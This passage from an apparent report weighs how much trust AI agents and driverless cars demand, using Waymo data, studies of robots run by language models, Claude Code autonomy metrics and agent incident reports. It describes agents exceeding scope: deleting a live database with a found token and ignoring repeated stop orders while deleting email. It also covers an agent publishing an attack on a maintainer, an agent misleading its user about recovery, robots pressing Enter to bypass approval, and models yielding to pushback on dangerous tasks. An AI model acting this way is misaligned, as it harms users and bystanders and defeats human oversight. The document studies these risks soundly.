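People also have little time to review what a driverless car does. A car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers about 95 feet a second. If a remote supervisor took ten seconds to approve a manoeuvre, the car would travel about 950 feet in the meantime. People can set limits beforehand and study failures afterwards, but they can't approve each action.

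An agent that works on a computer can usually stop safely when unsure, and in Bouke's model such stops lower the long-run risk. But a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new hazard, and stopping can do harm on city streets too. In March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to thevergetoday (2026). Companies must report crashes to the federal government, but those reports rarely include such delays.

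Finally, passengers choose to ride in a driverless car, but the pedestrians and cyclists around it have no say. Partly for these reasons, carmakers already apply stricter integrity levels to functions whose failure would do more harm.

### Where Waymo's cars may drive

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It limits the service to stated roads and conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. Its safety figures are based on miles driven on urban roads that it had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how the company expands in steps, with trials on closed courses and then phased testing on public roads. Before it releases new software, Waymo also prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable.

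Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, its cars had roughly 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020. The rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower. The analysis counts injuries to anyone involved, whoever was at fault.

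The human figures come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo's analysts excluded freeways and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. They also raised the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Even without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74%.

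The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a careful driver. The result also combines data from many versions of the software, and a good record for last year's version is only indirect evidence about this year's.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, found a smaller advantage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counted 64 crashes that researchers judged for themselves to be serious enough to report to the police. The crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall but higher in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The two studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each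 other. Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin.

### California's freeway bar

We can learn little about freeway driving from these miles, because Waymo left freeways out, having driven too few miles on them. It had offered passengers freeway rides in only five areas. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter recounts both events in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

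On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers passenger service and driverless testing. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, but kept driving on city streets and continued freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel.

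Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May 2026 and issued a recall over how its cars detected construction zones. A federal filing in June described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year, but the incursions continued despite its corrective measures. The state now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on freeways.

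Waymo says the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, so it would add nothing to the company's crash rate. It was sensible for the regulator to act on out-of-scope actions even though they happened to do no harm, just as a company testing a purchasing agent should count the forbidden payments its bank blocked.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

If a car has a chance r of causing some event, such as a death, in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. The highest rate that remains plausible after n miles with no events is the one that makes this chance 5%, which gives rn = −ln 0.05, or about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n.

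American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show that they were no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Google's cars, which later became Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death by the end of 2015. By the same rule, that record showed only that their death rate was less than about 210 times the human rate.

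Real cars will also have some crashes, which raises the distance needed. After one death, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the car would need to drive 435 million miles. To estimate a rate to within 20%, researchers must observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events. At the human death rate, observing that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes.

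| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, given no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

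They concluded that road testing alone could not establish before deployment that the cars were safe, at least as measured by deaths and injuries. Developers would also need simulations, pilot studies and other methods, and even then some uncertainty would remain.

Waymo's 271 million miles are more than enough to judge injuries, but Waymo says they are still too few to judge deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. A large improvement takes fewer miles to prove than a small one. If Waymo's cars cut deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that they were safer than human drivers.

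A bigger fleet would collect the miles faster. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor accepts the conclusion but asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a test with 100,000 cars on public roads would be hard to distinguish from deployment.

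The practical answer has been to expand use in stages. Testimony from RAND (2018), the research organisation where Kalra and Paddock worked, recommended letting use and exposure grow as cars met increasingly strict safety criteria. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that waiting has drawbacks too, because cars released early might improve sooner and save more lives overall, though a bad crash could turn the public against them.

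The rule applies only when the miles ahead resemble those already driven. When Waymo moved onto freeways, it had plenty of evidence about its cars at city junctions but little about freeway work zones. The same problem arises when an AI agent gets a new tool or underlying model, and companies change agents' models far more often than cities redesign their roads.

### Robots run by language models

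Waymo built its system for one job, but robots can now run on general-purpose language models, which use camera images to choose commands for an arm. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Inspect Robots* that these models could stack bowls and put caps on pens without special training, and that newer models did much better. The researchers placed software between the model and the arm to limit how far the arm could move at once. In earlier tests by another team, unsafe commands from GPT-6 Astra damaged the hardware and eventually halted the evaluation.

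In an audit first posted in 2024, Hundt and colleagues warned that robots driven by language models risked acting in discriminatory, violent and unlawful ways. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), Sun, Leet and colleagues tested whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in conversation also refuses it when it controls a robot. Their five tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver into a toaster, and a lithium battery pack into water. Seven leading models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot.

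Results on a real robot were similar. Models that chose gripper positions refused 18% of 612 trials, and models that set joint angles refused 41% of 252. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot. Naming the objects for the models didn't help in simulation, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation.

The trial records show several kinds of failure. Some models mistook a baby doll for a bag. Others recognised an object but didn't think through what would happen to it. In 174 runs where models went along with the burner request, none mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models cite these dangers in conversation. In other runs, the model seemed to understand the danger and went ahead anyway. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour them together in 18. A factory owner whose robot did this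 would find it hard to tell whether its skill or its values were at fault.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) studied ordinary requests that are dangerous only because of something in the scene. In one, someone clearing a kitchen worktop asks the robot to move a knife, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Across six models and 11 tasks, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% when the models answered a question in chat to 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. In 73% of unsafe runs, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, poured the bleach anyway, and planned to mention the gas in its report.

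The whole increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rose from 2% to 80%. The three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable rise. Sun and colleagues got a different result with seven models, all of them closed. Newer models can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-6 Astra was tested in both studies. SayDo gave its models more background and a way to speak to the operator, which may have encouraged them to raise concerns.

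The safer models had other weaknesses. When they refused, Alt's simulated operator pushed back, starting with a reassurance that added no information about the hazard. In the 220 runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 controlled a robot step by step, it acted unsafely on the original request in only 2, but gave in to the pushback in another 54. The two GPT models never gave in, but they left 20% and 28% of harmless tasks unfinished. They also usually declined dangerous tasks even when a safe way to do them was available.

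Models' planning also seems to improve faster than their ability to avoid danger. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models written planning tasks and used a program to check each plan for dangers. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. Among 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size raised the rate of planning success by about 27 percentage points and the rate of avoiding danger by fewer than 5.

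All these researchers chose tasks likely to cause mistakes, so the percentages don't predict accidents per hour of ordinary work. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that on RoboRisk, a set of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, the share of tasks in which a model caused harm ranged from 9% to 77% across six leading models. SayDo's models give one command at a time to an arm in a mostly still scene, so it hardly tests split-second decisions.

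### Reliability and breadth of values

The claim that physical action demands the most trust conflates two requirements. One is reliability, or how rarely the system goes wrong in familiar situations. The other is breadth of values, or the range of considerations it must weigh properly.

A driverless car must be extremely reliable. Waymo's cars have an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles. If a car averages 25 miles an hour and makes ten decisions a second, it makes about 2 billion decisions over that distance. Many bad decisions don't cause a crash, so the tolerable error rate is higher than one in 2 billion, but still tiny. By comparison, the agent in the open-world payment job could overstep once in 250,000 steps.

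The car's values can be narrow, though. It must avoid hitting people, obey traffic law, make way for emergency vehicles and get its passenger to the right address. It doesn't have to decide whether to lie to a supplier, or what a job candidate has a right to know. The highway code already covers most of the values it needs, and its designers can test the rest on the roads where it will drive. The freeway incidents show that even in driving, designers handled some situations badly. But nothing suggests that the cars prioritised speed over a construction crew's safety. They more likely failed to recognise the closure or had no suitable response to it.

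A purchasing agent has nearly the opposite profile. The company can tolerate it choosing the wrong paper supplier every month, but the agent must weigh honesty, competition law, customers' complaints and staff welfare, often in cases nobody foresaw.

A general-purpose household robot has to handle knives and hot pans reliably, and it also has to know that a toy box is a bad place for a knife. It needs social knowledge too. Zhang, Qu and colleagues tested models on dangers that included a robot invading someone's privacy or interrupting a church service. Such social dangers made up about 16% of the tasks where models most easily avoided danger, and 43% of those where they most often failed. The household robot therefore probably demands more trust than a driverless taxi, even though the taxi is heavier and faster.

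### What actuators add to network access

An agent without a body can still cause physical harm. With money and a network connection, it can hire people, as Andon Labs' shop agent Luna did, or send commands to machines elsewhere. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) studied coding agents that wrote programs to control a robot arm, using it as one more tool alongside the files, email and web access they use for other work.

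The agent can edit a settings file to change how far its robot arm's joints will turn in every later job. It can also use the arm to press Enter on a keyboard, confirming an installation that its software would have required a person to approve. Sun and Zhang ran 36 risky tasks with three models, and no model refused a task or asked for confirmation.

An AI that controls a machine directly does not need people to carry out its plans. Mona's staff objected to putting eggs in the high-speed oven, but a robot might have put them in. If staff would stop nine dangerous orders in ten, replacing them with a robot that stops none makes such an order ten times as likely to be carried out. Hired people are an imperfect safeguard, because an agent can divide a harmful plan into jobs that each look innocent. But they can object, and they usually work slowly enough for someone to step in.

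Apart from this, actuators mainly add speed and make stopping less safe, but they don't by themselves add reach. An arm bolted to a bench can hurt only people near it, and a fence can keep them away, while a networked agent can write to thousands of strangers in an afternoon. The fenced arm therefore demands much less trust than the purchasing agent. An agent that controls a factory's machines remotely demands at least as much trust as one installed in them.

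Physical limits are also easier to enforce. California could remove freeways from Waymo's permit and leave its city service running, because it is clear where a freeway begins. A company that wanted its AI purchasing agent to negotiate without making unfair deals would have no equally clear boundary to enforce.

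## Usage data on the freedom people grant to agents

Companies can bound programming much more easily than purchasing, and programming has become the first bounded digital job that agents do on a large scale. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents drafted over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) on the code-hosting site GitHub in September, up from 17% in March. Records of this work show how much freedom people give agents when people can choose.

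### Why programming came first

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes the loop in which a coding agent works. Software sends the user's request to a language model and checks the reply for tool calls, such as a command to edit a file or run a program. It may ask the user's permission before running a sensitive tool, and the user can choose to allow each tool always, case by case or never. After the software runs a tool, it returns the result to the model, and the loop continues until the task is finished.

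Programmers' usual methods limit the damage this loop can do. The agent edits a copy of the project, so the version that customers use doesn't change. Automatic tests run the new code and report failures, often within minutes. Version control software records successive states of the project, so a programmer can compare the agent's changes line by line and return to an earlier state. Someone then decides whether to merge the changes into the shared code. Programmers developed these methods long before they had agents, to protect projects from one another's mistakes.

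Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that people can test, compare and review software before releasing it, while checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

### How a coding job loses its boundary

A coding job stays bounded only while certain conditions hold. The table lists four and gives examples of Anthropic's own agents breaking them or trying to. The examples come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

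| Condition | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no key to anything valuable | Someone leaves a live credential within its reach | After a login error, an agent searched settings files for other access keys |
| The agent can't send data out | It has an open network connection | When an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the report on a public site |
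| The agent changes only its own copy | Its commands reach a shared production system, meaning one in live use | An agent tried to restructure a production database |
| People can undo its changes | Its commands reach the shared history too | An agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared server |

Version control can restore a file, but it can't recall a password that an agent has published, and tests catch only the kinds of error that somebody thought to test for. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source programmers had agreed to share. A scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines when agents wrote more than 99% of the code, and 0.12 when people wrote all of it. Agents may not account for the whole gap, because people may give them different kinds of code from the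 kinds they write themselves. A security flaw can do a lot of harm once customers are using the code, though it does none while it is only in the agent's copy.

The person who decides whether to merge an agent's code is the last safeguard. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) found that 58% of 7,581 pull requests written by GitHub's agent involved no human intervention. Some people may have read the agent's work carefully and found nothing to change, so this figure doesn't show how many requests went unread.

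### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, used two datasets. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic saw these calls one at a time and couldn't reconstruct whole runs. The second came from Claude Code, its own coding agent, where it could follow a session from start to finish.

About 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. In 73% of the calls, a person seemed to be involved in some way, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

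Claude made these judgements, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. In the checks they could do, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported a person who wasn't there. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Customers may also have reviewed some actions later, which Claude could not have seen. Claude also couldn't tell whether an action was real, and many of the calls that looked riskiest were probably security tests.

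The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is an average over a sample in which software engineering made up nearly half the calls, and the share would probably be higher in purchasing. Even a small share adds up over a long run. At 0.8%, a purchasing agent that took 5,000 steps in a quarter would take 40 irreversible actions.

People were less involved in harder tasks. Claude detected human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may also bring harder tasks.

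Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly.

Users gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that users were moving from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

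This is plausible, but the figures don't show that the watching worked. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), so many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. Some actions, such as a deletion that takes less than a second, are too fast for a person to interrupt. Experienced users may also have interrupted more because their tasks were harder.

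Baumann and colleagues concluded from independent data that autonomy is growing faster than oversight. Anthropic had found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In the shared sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, it asked in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 4.5%. Users also objected to the agent's work after about 46% of turns. Both samples are partial, since Anthropic's covers only its own product and the other covers only programmers willing to publish their sessions.

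In a bounded job, it is often good enough to object after an agent has acted. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote in these sessions ended up in the saved project, and the rest wasted little more than time and computing. It would be a much bigger problem if a purchasing manager objected to nearly half of an agent's orders after it had placed them.

### Whether models can handle more freedom

Anthropic argues that its data point to a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It offers three pieces of evidence. The longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests that existing models could already have worked for longer. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. METR estimated that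 Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes.

The main objection is that this argument treats capability as evidence of safety. A 50% time horizon doesn't measure what the model does to other people's files or money when it fails. Anthropic also acknowledges that time horizons and turn lengths aren't directly comparable.

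The steady growth is ambiguous too. Users may have learned that the agent deserved more freedom, or they may have stopped paying attention because nothing had gone wrong yet. The internal figures are better evidence that the freedom was deserved, since results improved as people intervened less. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and an agent can complete a task successfully and still do something outside its scope along the way.

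The claim is most convincing for bounded jobs. If an agent works in a sealed copy and good tests check the result, the main risk of letting it run for three hours instead of 40 minutes is wasted time. But when an agent has live access, users who stop it early may be right about the risk.

People are giving agents more to do. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied OpenAI's Codex, a rival to Claude Code. They found that the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Each week, more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at the same time at least once.

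### Automatic approval becomes the default

When Anthropic ran its autonomy study, Claude Code asked for approval before most actions unless the user changed the settings. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

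In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, replaces the person who approves actions. Reading files needs no check, and neither does editing files inside the project, because the user can review those edits through version control. The classifier checks most other actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval.

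Anthropic justifies the change by saying that people had largely stopped checking what agents do. Users approved 97% of permission requests, though most of the requests were probably harmless. About 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips nearly all checks. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends that mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where the agent is cut off from the rest of the computer. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions in this mode were isolated.

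It also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Yan's volunteers, who read requests in plain language, stopped a much larger share of out-of-scope actions.

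Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Bouke's formula shows why that matters over a long run. The table assumes that an agent takes 2,000 steps and attempts something dangerous on one in every 1,000.

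| Safeguard | Dangerous attempts that succeed | Chance of at least one harmful effect |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action, as in the experiment | 86% | 82% |
| The classifier reviews each action | 11% | 20% |
| The agent works in a copy that almost nothing can leave | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Replacing the person with the classifier lets the company accept an agent that oversteps about eight times as often, but sealing the copy helps far more. Willison similarly would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from installing a malicious package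 that looked like a normal part of the job.

The miss rate also depends on which actions the researchers test. In the tests Anthropic reported when it first described auto mode, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, one user had asked Claude to "clean up" a pull request, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

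Evidence from real sessions is harder to interpret because users choose between manual approval and auto mode. Anthropic re-examined sessions that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, it found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Some users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make auto mode look safer than it is.

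### Tools that act

The freedom an agent has also depends on which tools people connect to it. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 publicly available tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein used a Claude model to sort the tools into those that read data, those that help with reasoning and those that act, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

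Tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, mainly because tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer became more popular. General-purpose tools of this kind, which give access to an unconstrained environment, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads.

These shares are only a rough guide to what agents do. A download doesn't show that any agent used the tool, and Stein had download figures for only about a quarter of the tools. Developers usually publish several tools in one package, and Stein counted each package download as one use of every tool in it. Most of the tools that act support medium-stakes work such as editing files. A programmer may also install a browser tool just to test a web page on their own machine, which keeps the job bounded.

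The same browser tool can also let an agent act outside a bounded job, though, because it works on any site where the user is logged in. A company can block a tool that only sends payments, but it can't easily prevent every harmful click while letting an agent browse freely. Some developers are deliberately building payment tools, and the number of packages that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

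Agents with access to more are sometimes given more freedom too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) places chat assistants at the lower levels of Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy, where the user is an operator, collaborator or consultant. It places browser agents at the top two levels, where the user is an approver or observer. Two of them, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task had started. Version control can undo many of a coding agent's mistakes, but there is usually no similar way to undo a form that an agent submits on someone else's website.

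### Trust extended and trust demanded

Usage data measure how much people trust agents, which may be more or less than the job demands. They have been a weaker measure of that trust since August 2026, because a Claude Code user with automatic approval turned on may never have opened the settings, whereas in January such a user had chosen it. The person who grants the freedom may also not be the one harmed by a mistake, for example when an agent's code exposes customers' data.

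Even careful users learn little about rare disasters from experience. If someone has watched 750 sessions without a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3/750, or 0.4% of sessions, by the rule used for driverless cars. If a failure costs $250 in rework, the average loss is at most $1 a session, and the user can reasonably stop checking every step. If the agent can reach the company's bank account and a failure costs $99,000, the average loss could be as high as $396 a session. That limit holds only if the agent had access to the bank in all 750 sessions, because its behaviour could change when its access does.

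## Incident reports from single agents

Someone who uses an agent every day may never see it cause a disaster, so most of what the public knows about the worst failures comes from people describing them afterwards. Three incidents from early 2026 have first-hand accounts detailed enough to show roughly what each agent could access, how long it ran, whether anyone could have stopped it and whether anyone undid the damage.

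### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms and similar businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the database that held the live records of PocketOS's customers. Jer Crane, the company's founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

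The agent's task concerned only the test environment, but an access token stored in an unrelated file gave it full control of the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says that Railway never warned him it could do anything else. Critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane replied, according to Information Age. The agent could use the token either way, so its job demanded just as much trust.

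Nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds the deletion took. Crane wrote that it also removed the volume's backups, and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

That is only Crane's account, which he wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees on the main events but adds that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters and that it recovered the database. Crane later confirmed that the recent data was back. Crane says every Railway token carries full powers, while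 Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a similar statement when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it said it had guessed that this would affect only the test environment. If so, it misjudged the deletion's reach, which is a mistake of skill, in addition to exceeding its scope by deleting anything. But this answer is weak evidence, because a language model writes such an explanation after the event and may not be describing what caused its action.

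### An inbox and an ignored order to stop

In February 2026, an agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the open-source software that Shapira and colleagues also used. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes the screenshot she shared. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it started deleting emails anyway. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., she asked what it was doing and then told it to stop three times, but it kept going. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She ran to the computer running the agent and, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, had to shut down every process on it.

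*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of published incidents, reports that the agent had by then irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. The deletion may have been reversible, because the agent's messages in the screenshot refer to moving mail to the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days.

According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, Yue had first tried the agent on a small practice inbox, where it did well enough to earn her trust. She believes her real inbox was so large that the software had to summarise the earlier part of the session, and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. Her explanation fits Chen's experiments, in which agents followed the rules that a summary included and often broke those it left out. It doesn't explain why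 the agent also ignored her new messages.

The agent's success on a small inbox was therefore poor evidence of how it would handle a large one, even though Yue had given it much the same instruction. She also had no reliable way to stop it remotely, and she couldn't have learned this from the trial because she never needed to stop the agent during it.

### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. He explains that the project requires a person who understands the changes to be involved in any new code (quoted in jmason.ie, 2026). In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the proposal because it was evidently the work of an AI. The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh, according to *An AI Agent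 Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026).

Wang and colleagues say the agent looked up information about Shambaugh before publishing the post, which accused him of discriminatory gatekeeping. In his own account, The Shamblog's post of the same name, Shambaugh interprets the agent's post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. 404 Media pointed out at the time that nobody could tell from the public evidence whether an agent had acted alone or a person was pretending to be one.

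An anonymous operator came forward in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", The Decoder reports. The operator said the agent worked on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and ran scheduled tasks to find projects and check for mentions of itself. Longterm Wiki dates the dispute to 10–12 February and says the agent's account was ten days old when the dispute began. The operator's statement is one party's account, and it doesn't make clear how closely anyone was watching the agent.

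Isolating the agent protected the operator's computer but not Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish online. The operator could have insisted on approving each post, while Shambaugh could only close the proposal and answer in public. Removing the post wouldn't have undone the damage, since the story soon drew about 1,500 comments on the forum Hacker News. Ars Technica also published, and later withdrew, an article about the dispute containing quotations that Shambaugh never said or wrote.

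Of the three incidents, the public attack looks most like a value error. The agent that deleted the wrong database may have done so by accident, but the attacking agent doesn't seem to have misunderstood what its attack would do. Its operator's instructions might have encouraged the attack, though, in which case the operator would be partly at fault.

### Speed and recovery

The PocketOS deletion shows that a short run can be as dangerous as a long one, just as a single attempt can carry a high risk in Bouke's model. If one action can destroy a company's records, reviewing the agent's work every ten minutes won't prevent the loss.

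A person can prevent harm only by noticing the problem, deciding to act and getting a stop command to work before the action finishes. Crane had nine seconds to do all this. Yue noticed early enough to save some of her mail, but her commands had no effect until she reached the computer. In a case Bouke collected, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and the company didn't detect this until 11 August, 54 days later.

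Recovering the data usually depended on copies that the agent hadn't destroyed. PocketOS recovered because Railway kept off-site backups. Fortune (2026) describes a similar case in which Claude Code erased a website's live database, including years of course data, after an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, let it make changes to the site. A small set-up mistake on a new laptop had caused the software to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud service.

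Wang and colleagues describe an agent in Google's Antigravity coding tool that deleted a drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files. The owner couldn't recover most of the data. Backups don't help when an agent disrupts someone else's plans. Another agent, while exploring a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and then reported that it couldn't restore the person's place.

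An agent can also be wrong about whether the damage is reversible. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of a user, Lemkin, during a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), it then told him that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work, which appears to have been misleading.

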